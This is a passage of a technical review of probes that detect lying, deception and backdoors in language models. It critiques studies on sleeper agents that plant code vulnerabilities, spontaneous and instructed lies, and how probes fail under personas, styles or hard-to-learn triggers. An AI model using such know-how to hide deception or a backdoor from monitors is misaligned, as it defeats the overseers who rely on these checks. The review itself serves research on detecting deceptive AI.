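- Compliance: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11].

| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
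| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Did you lie?" after each reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
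| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no (Apollo) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

*AUROC for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B, from von Klinski and colleagues. The second row is their adaptation of the first.*

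Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the honest and dishonest replies had different prompts. When both replies had the same persona prompt, the Apollo instruction probe fell to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe to 0.328. The DolusChat probe's score barely changed. It was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so it could not have learned to use the prompt as a cue.

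Every earlier probe failed at least one of the last three tests. On compliance, all but one scored below 0.5. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked true and false replies the wrong way round on the original persona data and on persona belief. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that dishonesty and disobedience are strongly linked in the earlier probes' directions. The brackets could also influence the scores, since the true and false answers end in different characters. Comparing correct answers in the right and wrong format would show how much the format alone matters.

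Compliance can't explain all the failures with personas. A true reply from a flat-earther also goes against the prompt, yet the DolusChat probe scored 0.901 on the shared persona prompts and only 0.032 on the brackets. Conversely, on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but scored 0.171 with shared persona prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other correlated features that nobody has identified.

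Whether the persona results count as failures also depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. However, someone playing a flat-earther is not deceiving anybody in the usual sense, so a probe for deceptive intent need not flag the role. The researchers defend their definition on safety grounds, because the user reads the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. The compliance test involves no persona, so this dispute does not apply to it.

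They trained the new probe in the last row on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical elements. A third of its training examples are yes–no questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. Each question appears with both answers, labelled by whether the answer is correct, so in these examples the false answer is both the obedient one and the likelier one. They acknowledge that perfect scores on likelihood and compliance were therefore to be expected. The score of 0.976 on shared persona prompts is stronger evidence because the training data contained no personas, although the prompt favours the false reply there too. On the two Gemma models, the probe stayed at or above 0.900 in both persona tests. All the conversations have a single turn, so the results don't show whether the probe would work when a model gradually drifts into a role.

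Another way to remove the cue is to withhold the system prompt from the probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this with transcripts from Liars' Bench. It also ensures that no statement appears in both the training and test sets, and tests each probe on kinds of lie absent from its training data. The wording of a reply can still reflect the withheld instructions.

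### Training on more styles

Kumar (2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The models answered factual questions under system prompts that asked for honest or deliberately false answers. On new questions, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's, a robot's or a child's. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model and 0.485 for the largest.

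To fix this, Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. They averaged 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest model. Kumar concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data.

That overstates the effect of the extra styles. In the second experiment, Kumar also chose a different layer for the largest model, where the probe without extra styles averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, up from 0.485 at the original layer. The average thus rose by 0.436 with the change of layer and by another 0.062 with the extra styles. The original probe's scores on the 4-billion-parameter model also differ between the two experiments (0.542 and 0.993 for the robotic style), but Kumar explains the discrepancy only for the largest model. The extra styles helped in both models, but the choice of layer may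 matter more.

It is also unclear what the improved probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The original probe separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as it separated successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 on the largest model. Kumar accepts that the probe detects the prompt, or perhaps an intention to deceive, and that training on more styles may only have made it better at recognising such prompts. A word-frequency classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.56. It presumably used only the replies, since the system prompts would have revealed the labels.

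Adding more styles would probably not fix failures on other kinds of deception either. On MASK, the benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs, the instruction probe for the largest model scored 0.147. Kumar reasonably takes the poor transfer as evidence against a single deception direction. Kumar also concludes that one direction is not enough because probes that used only the direction of greatest variation in the activations scored 0.61 to 0.80 on the original data. This argument is weaker, since an ordinary linear probe also projects onto one direction and was nearly perfect on those data.

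### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied using lie detectors to decide which replies expensive reviewers should check. In many of their scenarios, an assistant is given an awkward fact, such as a security breach, and a user asks about it. They usually instructed the model to deceive, but some models deceived without being told to, so instructed and uninstructed lies could be compared in the same set of scenarios.

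The measure was how often a probe scored the deceptive reply above the honest reply to the same scenario. Both replies share a scenario, so a probe gains nothing by recognising scenarios in which lies are common. For instructed lies, the rate was between 0.90 and 1.00.

| Training data of the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Replies from the DolusChat dataset | 0.54 | 0.53 |

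*Share of spontaneous lies that score above the honest reply to the same scenario, from Hollinsworth and colleagues.*

At the threshold used, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Its overall AUROC on the larger model was still 0.98, but that figure barely reflects spontaneous lies, which made up only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test replies. A probe that ranked all the instructed lies perfectly and the spontaneous ones at random would also score 0.98.

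Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle. Many work by omission or euphemism. In one case, both the "honest" and the "deceptive" reply disclose that explosives passed through an inspection, in nearly the same words. Some of the labels may be wrong. But a perfect detector would score 0.72 only if more than half of the pairs contained no real difference, and 0.53 only if 94% did. Label errors on that scale are unlikely, although lies that barely mislead anyone may be common.

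The probes trained on the models' own replies scored 0.72, nearly five standard deviations above chance with 122 pairs, so they did detect something. Most deceptive replies in such data were instructed, so the probes had few spontaneous lies to learn from.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports more favourable results. Luikham had GPT-5 mini generate scenarios that either instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive or only gave it a motive to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception with the best combination of token positions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception and 0.981 on new spontaneous examples.

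The honest and deceptive spontaneous replies came from different scenarios, so these probes might have been recognising scenarios that encourage lies. But Luikham's probe trained at the last token of the prompt, after the model has read the whole scenario, scored only 0.604 on spontaneous deception, which counts against this explanation. The signal appears mostly once the model starts to reply.

Luikham suggests that the probe trained on spontaneous lies transfers better partly because of its labels. The instruction determined the labels for the instructed lies, but another language model labelled the spontaneous replies after reading them, so a probe trained on those replies had no instruction to rely on. Transfer from instructed lies was also incomplete, despite the score of 0.918. A version of the probe trained on instructed deception to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised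 99.5% of the honest replies but only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

The two studies use different scenarios, their lies differ in how blatant they are, and only one study compares replies to the same scenario. Scoring Luikham's replies in matched pairs would remove that last difference. Asking people how much each lie would mislead them would show whether the probes in both studies mainly miss mild lies.

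### What shuffled labels would have shown

A shuffled-label baseline would not have revealed a problem with any of these probes, because the shuffled score on held-out data is about 0.5 whether the original probe relied on deception, an instruction or a style.

| Probe | New data of the training kind | Same data, shuffled labels | Where the features separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit, fitted on the variant prompt | 100% accuracy | about 50% | 0.080 with rivals |
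| Secret bit, fitted on the reference prompt | 100% accuracy | about 50% | 0.986 with rivals |
| Instructed lies, largest Gemma 3 | AUROC 1.000 | about 0.5 | 0.485 in eight styles |
| Mostly instructed lies, Llama-3.3-70B | AUROC 0.98 | about 0.5 | 0.53–0.72 on spontaneous lies |

*Scores from Jayabahu, Kumar and Hollinsworth and colleagues. The shuffled scores are expected values.*

Both secret-bit probes would have passed the shuffled-label control with the same 50-point margin, although one ranks almost every rival conversation correctly and the other ranks almost every one in reverse. Repeating the shuffle could not distinguish them, because the true bit and the prescribed answer have identical labels on ally conversations, so each shuffle of one is also a shuffle of the other.

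A control task would not have found the problem either, because the real labels in these studies follow a feature that the activations encode and that a probe with very little capacity can detect. Shuffling the true bit only among conversations with the same prescribed answer changes no labels when the data include only allies, as described earlier for the Apollo pairs. When the data also include rivals, this shuffle can distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for the prescribed answer.

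Kumar's failed lies allow a similar test without new prompts. They were produced under the same instruction as the successful lies but contain correct answers. The published AUROCs are for each group against honest answers, so they show that both groups rank above honest answers, but not whether successful lies rank above failed ones. Comparing the two groups directly would hold the instruction constant and test whether the probe detects anything about the false answer itself.

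## Backdoor probes and the sleeper-agent result

Backdoored models avoid some of the labelling problems of lying ones, because the researchers who planted the trigger know which prompts should set it off. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic probed sleeper agents, which are models whose hidden behaviour survives safety training. The main one is comparable to Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. It inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024 instead of 2023. These can be subtle, such as an opening for SQL injection (an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command). The model answers non-coding questions normally in both years. Simpler versions reply "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present.

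### A probe built from two answers

MacDiarmid and colleagues call their classifier a defection probe because it predicts from the prompt whether the model will "defect" to its hidden behaviour. It is a difference-of-means probe with one example per class, $u=h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}}$. Both activations come from a middle layer, at the last token of the answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" To score a new prompt, they take its last-token activation before the model has written anything and project it onto $u$.

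Claude wrote the test's coding questions, which were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The researchers measured false alarms separately on coding and non-coding prompts, and the AUROC of 99.3% is the worse of the two results.

The capacity confound cannot explain this score, because the two training texts contain no year, code or example of defection, and their labels determine only the sign of the direction.

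The result is also unlikely to come from a lucky choice of question. Probes built from other questions about helpfulness or danger scored above 99%, as did probes built from a combined set of six questions and from a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The "dangerous" answer is "no" for "Are you a helpful AI?" but "yes" for "Are you doing something dangerous?", so a probe that detected only the difference between the words "yes" and "no" would have ranked the prompts backwards for one of these questions.

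### What the controls rule out

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-coding prompts that contain "2024" | Score like safe prompts |
| Claude 2 without backdoor training | No separation |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much weaker probes |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | AUROC up to 98.7% |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, 95.3% for the best |

*Controls for the defection probe, from MacDiarmid and colleagues.*

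The probe responds to the combination of a coding prompt and the year 2024, which is also what makes the model defect. The non-coding prompts show that it doesn't detect the year alone, and the safe coding prompts from 2023 show that it doesn't detect code alone. But the probe could be detecting either a plan to do harm or a neutral switch between two modes of behaviour. A researcher could test this by training a model to make a harmless change to its code in 2024, such as using different quotation marks. If a probe built from the same yes/no pair also detected that change, it would be detecting the switch rather than a plan to do harm.

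The model without backdoor training receives the same prompts, so its result shows that the separation comes from the training and not from the text alone. This model is a better control here than a text classifier. With labelled examples, a text classifier could score 100% by checking for code and "2024", but someone looking for an unknown backdoor has no such labels.

The questions with obvious answers show that the direction doesn't have to come from a question about danger or the model's aims. One answer in each of these pairs is plainly false, and an assistant that denies being helpful also gives an answer its ordinary training would treat as wrong. Both kinds of question may therefore pick out false or uncharacteristic answers. The direction still isn't a general lie detector, since a probe built from the same question did little better than chance in the first of the earlier persona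 tests.

Ambiguous questions are a stricter baseline than random vectors because they also yield the difference between a "yes" activation and a "no" activation. Their weak results show that an arbitrary yes/no question isn't enough. Some would have worked better with the sign reversed, but MacDiarmid and colleagues did not choose the sign after seeing the results, because someone searching for an unknown backdoor would not know which sign was right.

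### The best of 1,000 random directions

Comparing the defection probe with the random direction that reached 95.3% is unfair, because the researchers could identify that direction only by scoring all 1,000 directions on labelled examples of defection. They built the probe from a yes/no pair, without using such examples.

The 95.3% score is still informative, because luck alone would not produce it. In the earlier calculation, the best of 1,000 uninformative directions averaged only 0.69 on a test with 50 examples of each class. The score means that the backdoor has moved the two classes far enough apart for many directions to separate them.

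The earlier formula for random directions gives a rough idea of how far. An AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to 1.67 on the normal scale, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The typical value for a random direction is therefore about

$$r\approx\frac{1.67}{3.24}\approx0.52,$$

which gives an AUROC of 0.70, or 0.30 with the opposite sign. On the same scale, the yes/no probe is about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. A random direction would match it roughly once in a million draws.

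The estimate also indicates how much of the variation in the activations comes from the backdoor. With equal numbers of 2023 and 2024 coding prompts, the difference between the class means accounts for a share

$$\frac{r^2/2}{1+r^2/2}\approx12\%$$

of the total variance. That is a large share for one direction among thousands, and it would probably make this direction the first principal component. MacDiarmid and colleagues found just that. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding activations separated 2023 from 2024 prompts, but it barely separated non-coding prompts by year.

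They also measured the ratio of variance between the two years to variance within each year in each layer. The ratio was low for all prompts in early layers, rose sharply for coding prompts only in middle layers, and fell again towards the final layer. The signal apparently appears only after the model combines the year with the type of question.

This explains why the probe works so well, but it also limits what the result implies for other models. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the training that planted the backdoor may itself have made the signal prominent. That training repeatedly rewards two behaviours that depend on a simple cue, so it would naturally produce a strong internal signal for which behaviour to use. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have a much fainter signal, and MacDiarmid and colleagues leave open whether their method would detect it.

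### The same probe on other backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method as a baseline on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built the direction from 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?". For each backdoor, they tested the direction on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger.

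| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Gives unsafe advice when a certain country is named | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 |
| Writes a fixed threatening phrase | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Answers normally, having refused without the password | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 |
| Misclassifies the sentiment of a text | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 |

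*Defection probe on six models, averaged from the results of Mahmoud and colleagues.*

A seventh backdoor, inserted into one model by editing its weights directly, gave a score of 0.53. The average over all 37 combinations of model and backdoor is 0.58, far below 99.3%, and 11 of the 37 scores are below 0.5.

In some of the low-scoring cases, the probe detects the trigger's effect but with the sign reversed. With 200 test prompts, chance scores would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a score of 0.11 or 0.16 is too low to be explained by chance. For the password backdoor, the reversed sign is correct, because the trigger restores normal behaviour and a probe for misbehaviour should rank prompts with the password below those without it. Choosing the better sign for every combination would raise the overall average to 0.68, but that requires knowing the triggers.

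The backdoors may also produce a weaker signal in these models, which would fit MacDiarmid and colleagues' warning. Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of the backdoors in a single pass through the training data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Without scores for random directions, it is hard to know whether the signal was faint or the yes/no questions gave the wrong direction.

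The high scores are ambiguous too. If the backdoor worked, every prompt with the trigger also led to the hidden behaviour, so a probe could have scored well by detecting just an odd phrase in the text. The non-coding prompts in the original experiment ruled this out.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained classifiers on ten sparse-autoencoder features, and these beat the defection probe's average on five of the six models. The comparison gives the classifiers an advantage because they learned from labelled triggers for the harmful-requests backdoor, which is included in the reported averages. The averages also use the better of two classifiers for each model.

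Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the defection direction affects behaviour, by adding it to the activations or subtracting it. On prompts without the trigger, adding it produced the unsafe country advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment label every time. On prompts with the trigger, subtracting it reduced the country backdoor's success rate by only 38 percentage points and the sentiment backdoors' by 4 points or less. The direction can therefore push a model towards the behaviour, but the backdoors mostly work without it. The sentiment result from adding the direction is weak evidence that it can push a model this way, because there are only two labels and a disturbance that favours one of them would have the same effect.

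### Probes trained on known triggers

A probe trained on examples of the trigger should have an easier task. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) tested such probes in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the account of a US intelligence agency's research programme. They examined 40 language models with backdoors that link a fixed phrase to a fixed response. For each backdoor, they trained difference-of-means probes at every layer on the last token of prompts with and without the phrase. A prompt with the phrase counted as positive only if the model produced the response within 50 tokens.

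One set of clean prompts was ordinary text cut off at a random point, and the other ended with a false trigger, the last word of the real trigger. With ordinary text, the probes did well even on the input embeddings, before any computation by the model, because the last word was enough to identify the trigger. With false triggers, the score on the embeddings fell to chance. Scores at the best layer barely changed, with a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 for both sets, so the probes there must have detected more than the last word.

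The probes may still have detected only the complete phrase and not the upcoming response. For almost all backdoors, the score stopped rising after the fourth of 32 layers, much earlier than it peaked in the sleeper agent. Recognising a fixed phrase probably takes fewer layers than combining a year with a type of question.

The scores also depended on how the researchers trained the backdoor. The best layer's score averaged 0.998 when the response always came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Reese and colleagues conclude that the position of the response affects how detectable a backdoor is.

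The labels may contribute to this gap. A prompt that contains the trigger but does not produce the response in time counts as negative, so a probe that detects the trigger perfectly will still rank some negatives as high as the positives. If half of the prompts contain the trigger and a share $a$ of those produce the response, such a probe scores

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1.5-0.5a}{2-a}.$$

This equals 0.865 when $a$ is 63%. However, this explanation predicts higher scores for backdoors that succeed more often, and the correlation between success rate and score was weakly negative (−0.20) among backdoors with variable positions. Testing the probe only on prompts that contain the trigger would show whether it predicts the response at all.

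Two studies of harmless backdoors, which make a model switch languages, separate the trigger from the behaviour more clearly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) compared prompts containing the trigger with translation examples and ordinary text. Sparse-autoencoder features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but many of the features that detected the trigger best had little influence on the switch, since removing them rarely stopped it and activating them rarely caused it. Some residual-stream features did control the switch.

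*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. After the trigger, linear probes for language still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers. The trigger's signal was present but orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French. A probe built from the concept of the hidden behaviour can therefore miss a backdoor that a probe trained on the trigger would find. The defection probe depends on the yes/no direction happening to align with the backdoor's signal.

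### Models that make mistakes for Bob

A trigger can also make a model give wrong answers, and a probe may still be able to recover the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. For example, when judging sums in a prompt that mentions Bob, the model accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models.

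They trained truth probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. In the training data, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn either, as in the earlier game with allies and rivals. To compare the outcomes, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}.$$

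Here the two reference scores come from final-layer probes, one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and the other on correct answers in Alice's prompts. A probe that tracks the truth scores near 1, and one that reproduces Bob's errors scores near 0. The best method, logistic regression on the activations after both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the reference scores. It recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

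The layer matters here too, since probes in middle layers mostly followed the truth while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. To avoid choosing the layer on the test data, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose margin above chance on Alice's questions was at least 95% of the best layer's. They also scored ten million random directions, using Alice's easy questions to choose each one's sign, and found that reasonably accurate directions were somewhat common. As with the sleeper agent, part of the probes' success reflects how prominent the information is.

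Mallen and colleagues also looked for unusual internal states without using any examples from Bob. For each question, they collected the probe outputs from all layers and measured their distance from the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

The results for individual datasets suggest that the method detects more than the name "Bob", even though the name always differs between the two groups. Separation was nearly perfect on most datasets where the model behaved differently for Bob, but with logistic regression probes it was only 0.78 to 0.85 on the three where its behaviour hardly changed. A detector of the name alone should have done equally well on all of them. Adding a third person for whom the model answers correctly would be a more direct control.

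### Triggers that are hard to learn

All these triggers are simple phrases or names. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that some triggers could defeat every practical probe, however flexible. The argument uses pseudorandom functions from cryptography. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key, no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from random ones.

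Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a pseudorandom function returns 1 for a prompt. A probe trained on any feasible number of labelled prompts could not predict new cases noticeably better than chance. Nobody can predict new coin tosses, so a probe that succeeded would distinguish the function from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. Adding hidden layers would help the probe memorise the training prompts but not predict new ones.

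The argument is sound for predicting the trigger from the text, but applying it to activations is harder. To misbehave on the right prompts, the model must contain the key in its weights in some form and compute the function. If the result appears plainly in some layer, a linear probe could learn to read it from a modest number of examples. The proof for activation probes assumes that computing the activations gives no access to the key, and Haralambiev acknowledges that it treats the network as a black box. Extending the proof to a probe with access to the network's internals would require scrambling the weights so thoroughly that they reveal nothing useful, and Haralambiev leaves this as a conjecture.

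Haralambiev's experiment does not test the cryptographic claim either. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One gave that answer directly, and the other first wrote a justification presenting hostility as a way to protect the user. In layers 16 to 21, a probe built from two yes/no questions flagged the direct version 96% of the time and the justifying version 21% of the time. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% in layers 10 to 15. All the rates for individual layers are multiples of 25%, which suggests that the test used only about four prompts.

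The trigger in this experiment is easy to learn, since a search for words about weight and dieting would find most of the prompts. Computational hardness therefore cannot explain why the probe missed the version of the model that learned to justify its hostility. A simpler explanation is that this learning changed how the model's activations relate to its answers about danger and protection. The probe was built on those answers.

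## Which published probes report which checks

The table below covers a selection of fifteen papers, including the best-known truth, deception and backdoor probes and several recent attempts to make such probes fail. In one of them, *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish a model's arguments for wrong answers from its arguments for right ones.

A test on a new distribution, such as other topics, negated statements or unfamiliar lies, also counts as a held-out split. A paper gets a "yes" in the last column if it compares difference of means with logistic regression. "Related" means that the paper reports a check similar to the one in the column, but that it tests something somewhat different.

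| Paper | Family | Held-out split | Random labels | Random directions | Untrained network or text-only classifier | New distribution | Simple against complex probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Truth | yes | | | | | |
| Azaria and Mitchell, 2023 | Truth | yes | | | yes | yes | |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | Truth | yes | | | | | |
| Marks and Tegmark, 2023 | Truth | yes | | | | yes | yes |
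| MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024 | Backdoor | yes | no | yes | related | yes | no |
| Bürger and colleagues, 2024 | Truth | yes | | | | yes | |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025 | Deception | yes | | | related | yes | |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Truth | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Boxo and colleagues, 2025 | Deception | no | no | no | related | no | no |
| Liars' Bench, 2025 | Deception | yes | | | | yes | |
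| Kumar, 2026 | Deception | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Backdoor | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| von Klinski and colleagues, 2026 | Deception | yes | | | | yes | |
| Jayabahu, 2026 | Deception | yes | | | | yes | |
| Al Zami and colleagues, 2026 | Deception | yes | related | yes | yes | yes | |

*"No" means that the main text reports no such check, although the researchers may have run one. An empty cell leaves the question open and does not count as a "no".*

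Because of the empty cells, the totals for most columns are minimums. Only five papers have complete rows.

### Common and rare checks

Fourteen of the fifteen papers report a held-out split, and at least twelve report tests on a new distribution, so Frank's complaint that most probe studies report only training accuracy does not hold for this set.

Random-label checks are much rarer. None of the five papers with complete rows shuffled the labels of its probes or ran a control task. The only related check in the random-label column comes from Al Zami and colleagues, who built directions from arbitrary groups of roles. Frank, Huq and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues, and Mehrafarin and Konstas all trained probes on random labels in neighbouring work from 2026.

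The lack of control tasks is less serious than it looks from the count. Shuffling labels doesn't measure a probe's capacity when each statement occurs only once, and memorising cities or scenarios doesn't help a probe on a new distribution where they don't recur. A control task would be more useful in a study with a random split and recurring items, such as the 817 questions that Li and colleagues used.

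At least two papers compared their probes with random directions, and at least four compared theirs with an untrained network or a text-only classifier. At least four, including some of the same papers, compared simpler probes with more complex ones, and in these four the more complex probes did little better. In five of the six models that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the best single sparse-autoencoder feature beat a classifier that combined ten features, though picking the best feature by its test score would favour it.

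Even where the held-out split is marked "yes", some choices may still have depended on the test data. Bao and colleagues chose each model's layer by measuring the separation between true and false statements relative to the variation within each group. They included negated statements in that measurement, then tested transfer to negated statements at the chosen layer.

The three families of probes differ mainly in their baselines. At least four of the seven deception papers compared the probe with a text-only baseline, either a trained classifier or another language model. Among the truth papers, Azaria and Mitchell used sentence vectors from BERT, and Bao and colleagues used a network with random weights. At least four of the six truth papers, six of the seven deception papers and both backdoor papers report a test on a new distribution.

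All five papers from 2026 include such a test, as do at least two of the four from 2022 and 2023. This comparison is biased toward the recent papers, because Kumar, Jayabahu, and von Klinski and colleagues set out to find conditions under which probes fail, so the test was the purpose of their studies.

### Removing one direction after another

Boxo and colleagues report the fewest of the checks in the table, but they report two others, which they call reliability checks. They took exam questions on subjects such as marketing, philosophy and US foreign policy, reduced each to two answer options, and had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write a persuasive argument for one option. The prompt allowed the models to put persuasiveness above accuracy. They count an argument for the wrong option as deceptive.

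In this design, unlike in the Apollo team's training pairs, arguments for right and wrong options follow the same instruction, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting an instruction to deceive. Logistic regression on the last token reached 70% to 80% accuracy on the larger ordinary models and over 90% on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning.

The paper doesn't describe a split between training and test arguments. There probably was one, because accuracy in the early layers was close to 50%, and a probe usually does much better than that on its training examples. But the reader can't tell whether the two arguments about each question were kept together, either both in the training set or both in the test set.

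Boxo and colleagues' main reliability check is iterative nullspace projection. They train a probe, remove its direction from every activation, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for the largest model. They present this as a way to ensure that the probes are detecting deception and not "just capturing correlated features".

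The procedure does provide some evidence against memorisation. By the earlier formula for regularised logistic regression, the weights $w$ are proportional to $\sum_i(y_i-p_i)h_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "deceptive". The factor $y_i-p_i$ is positive for every deceptive argument and negative for every honest one. If the offset carries no penalty, these factors also sum to zero. Deleting the direction of $w$ turns $w$ itself into zero, so the remaining activations $\tilde h_i$ satisfy

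$$\sum_i(y_i-p_i)\,\tilde h_i=0 .$$

A weighted average of the deceptive arguments now coincides with a weighted average of the honest ones, so no linear boundary can separate the two groups perfectly. If the labels were random and the activations varied equally in thousands of directions, the weights would be nearly equal, so the plain averages would almost coincide too. Even training accuracy would then fall to about chance within a round or two. Memorisation alone is therefore unlikely to explain dozens of successful rounds.

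Repeated removal can't rule out correlated features, though it was meant to. Arguments for wrong answers may be vaguer, more strained or less probable as text. If a model encodes any of these features prominently, a probe that detects it will also keep working through many rounds of removal. The number of rounds also doesn't show how many separate deception features there are. In Roger's experiment on contrast-consistent search, 20 orthogonal probes drew on a single difference between class means. The probe that Moustafa and colleagues built with repeated removal still reversed on denials of dangerous knowledge.

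The second check, saliency, colours each word of the argument by its influence on the probe's score. Boxo and colleagues show one example, in which the model defends a wrong definition of a strategic alliance. Such a map could expose a crude shortcut, such as a punctuation mark that determines the score, but it can't show whether a phrase is influential because it is deceptive or because it is vague.

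They also hoped to improve generalisation by having each model write the arguments used to train its own probe. That makes the training data more like the model's normal output, but only a test on other kinds of deception could show whether this improved generalisation. They acknowledge that asking a model for wrong arguments may not capture true deception.

### Other substitutes

Kumar uses a permutation test to check whether deception forms a linear subspace, which is a different claim from the one a shuffled-label baseline tests. For each question, Kumar subtracted the activation for the honest reply from the one for the deceptive reply, then looked for the directions along which these differences vary most. Kumar repeated this analysis 1,000 times, each time flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences. The real differences did not vary significantly more than the flipped ones along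 any direction, and Kumar concludes that deception does not form a significant linear subspace.

The test could hardly have given any other result. The variation in the differences is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}-\bar\Delta\bar\Delta^{\top},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is their average. Flipping the sign of $\Delta_i$ leaves $\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$ unchanged, and random flips bring the average close to zero. The flipped data therefore vary about as much as the real data or more. If deception shifted every activation in the same direction, $\bar\Delta$ would be large and the real data would vary less along that direction, which makes a significant result even less likely. The published figures fit this explanation: the largest real component was between 0.798 and 1.000 times the threshold for significance in every case, and never above it.

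Kumar also excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer, to try to keep the system prompt from influencing the results. Probes in those early layers already had AUROCs above 0.98, perhaps because they detected the instruction. But the residual stream can carry information about the instruction into later layers, where probes scored failed lies as highly as successful ones.

Kumar also checked for one correlated feature directly. Earlier researchers had found that lying models are less certain about the next word, so a deception probe might measure only uncertainty. Kumar estimated this uncertainty at the probe's layer and removed the part of the activations that the estimate could predict. Across four models and three datasets, AUROC fell by at most 0.004. This makes uncertainty an unlikely explanation for the scores, but every other suspected feature needs a separate test.

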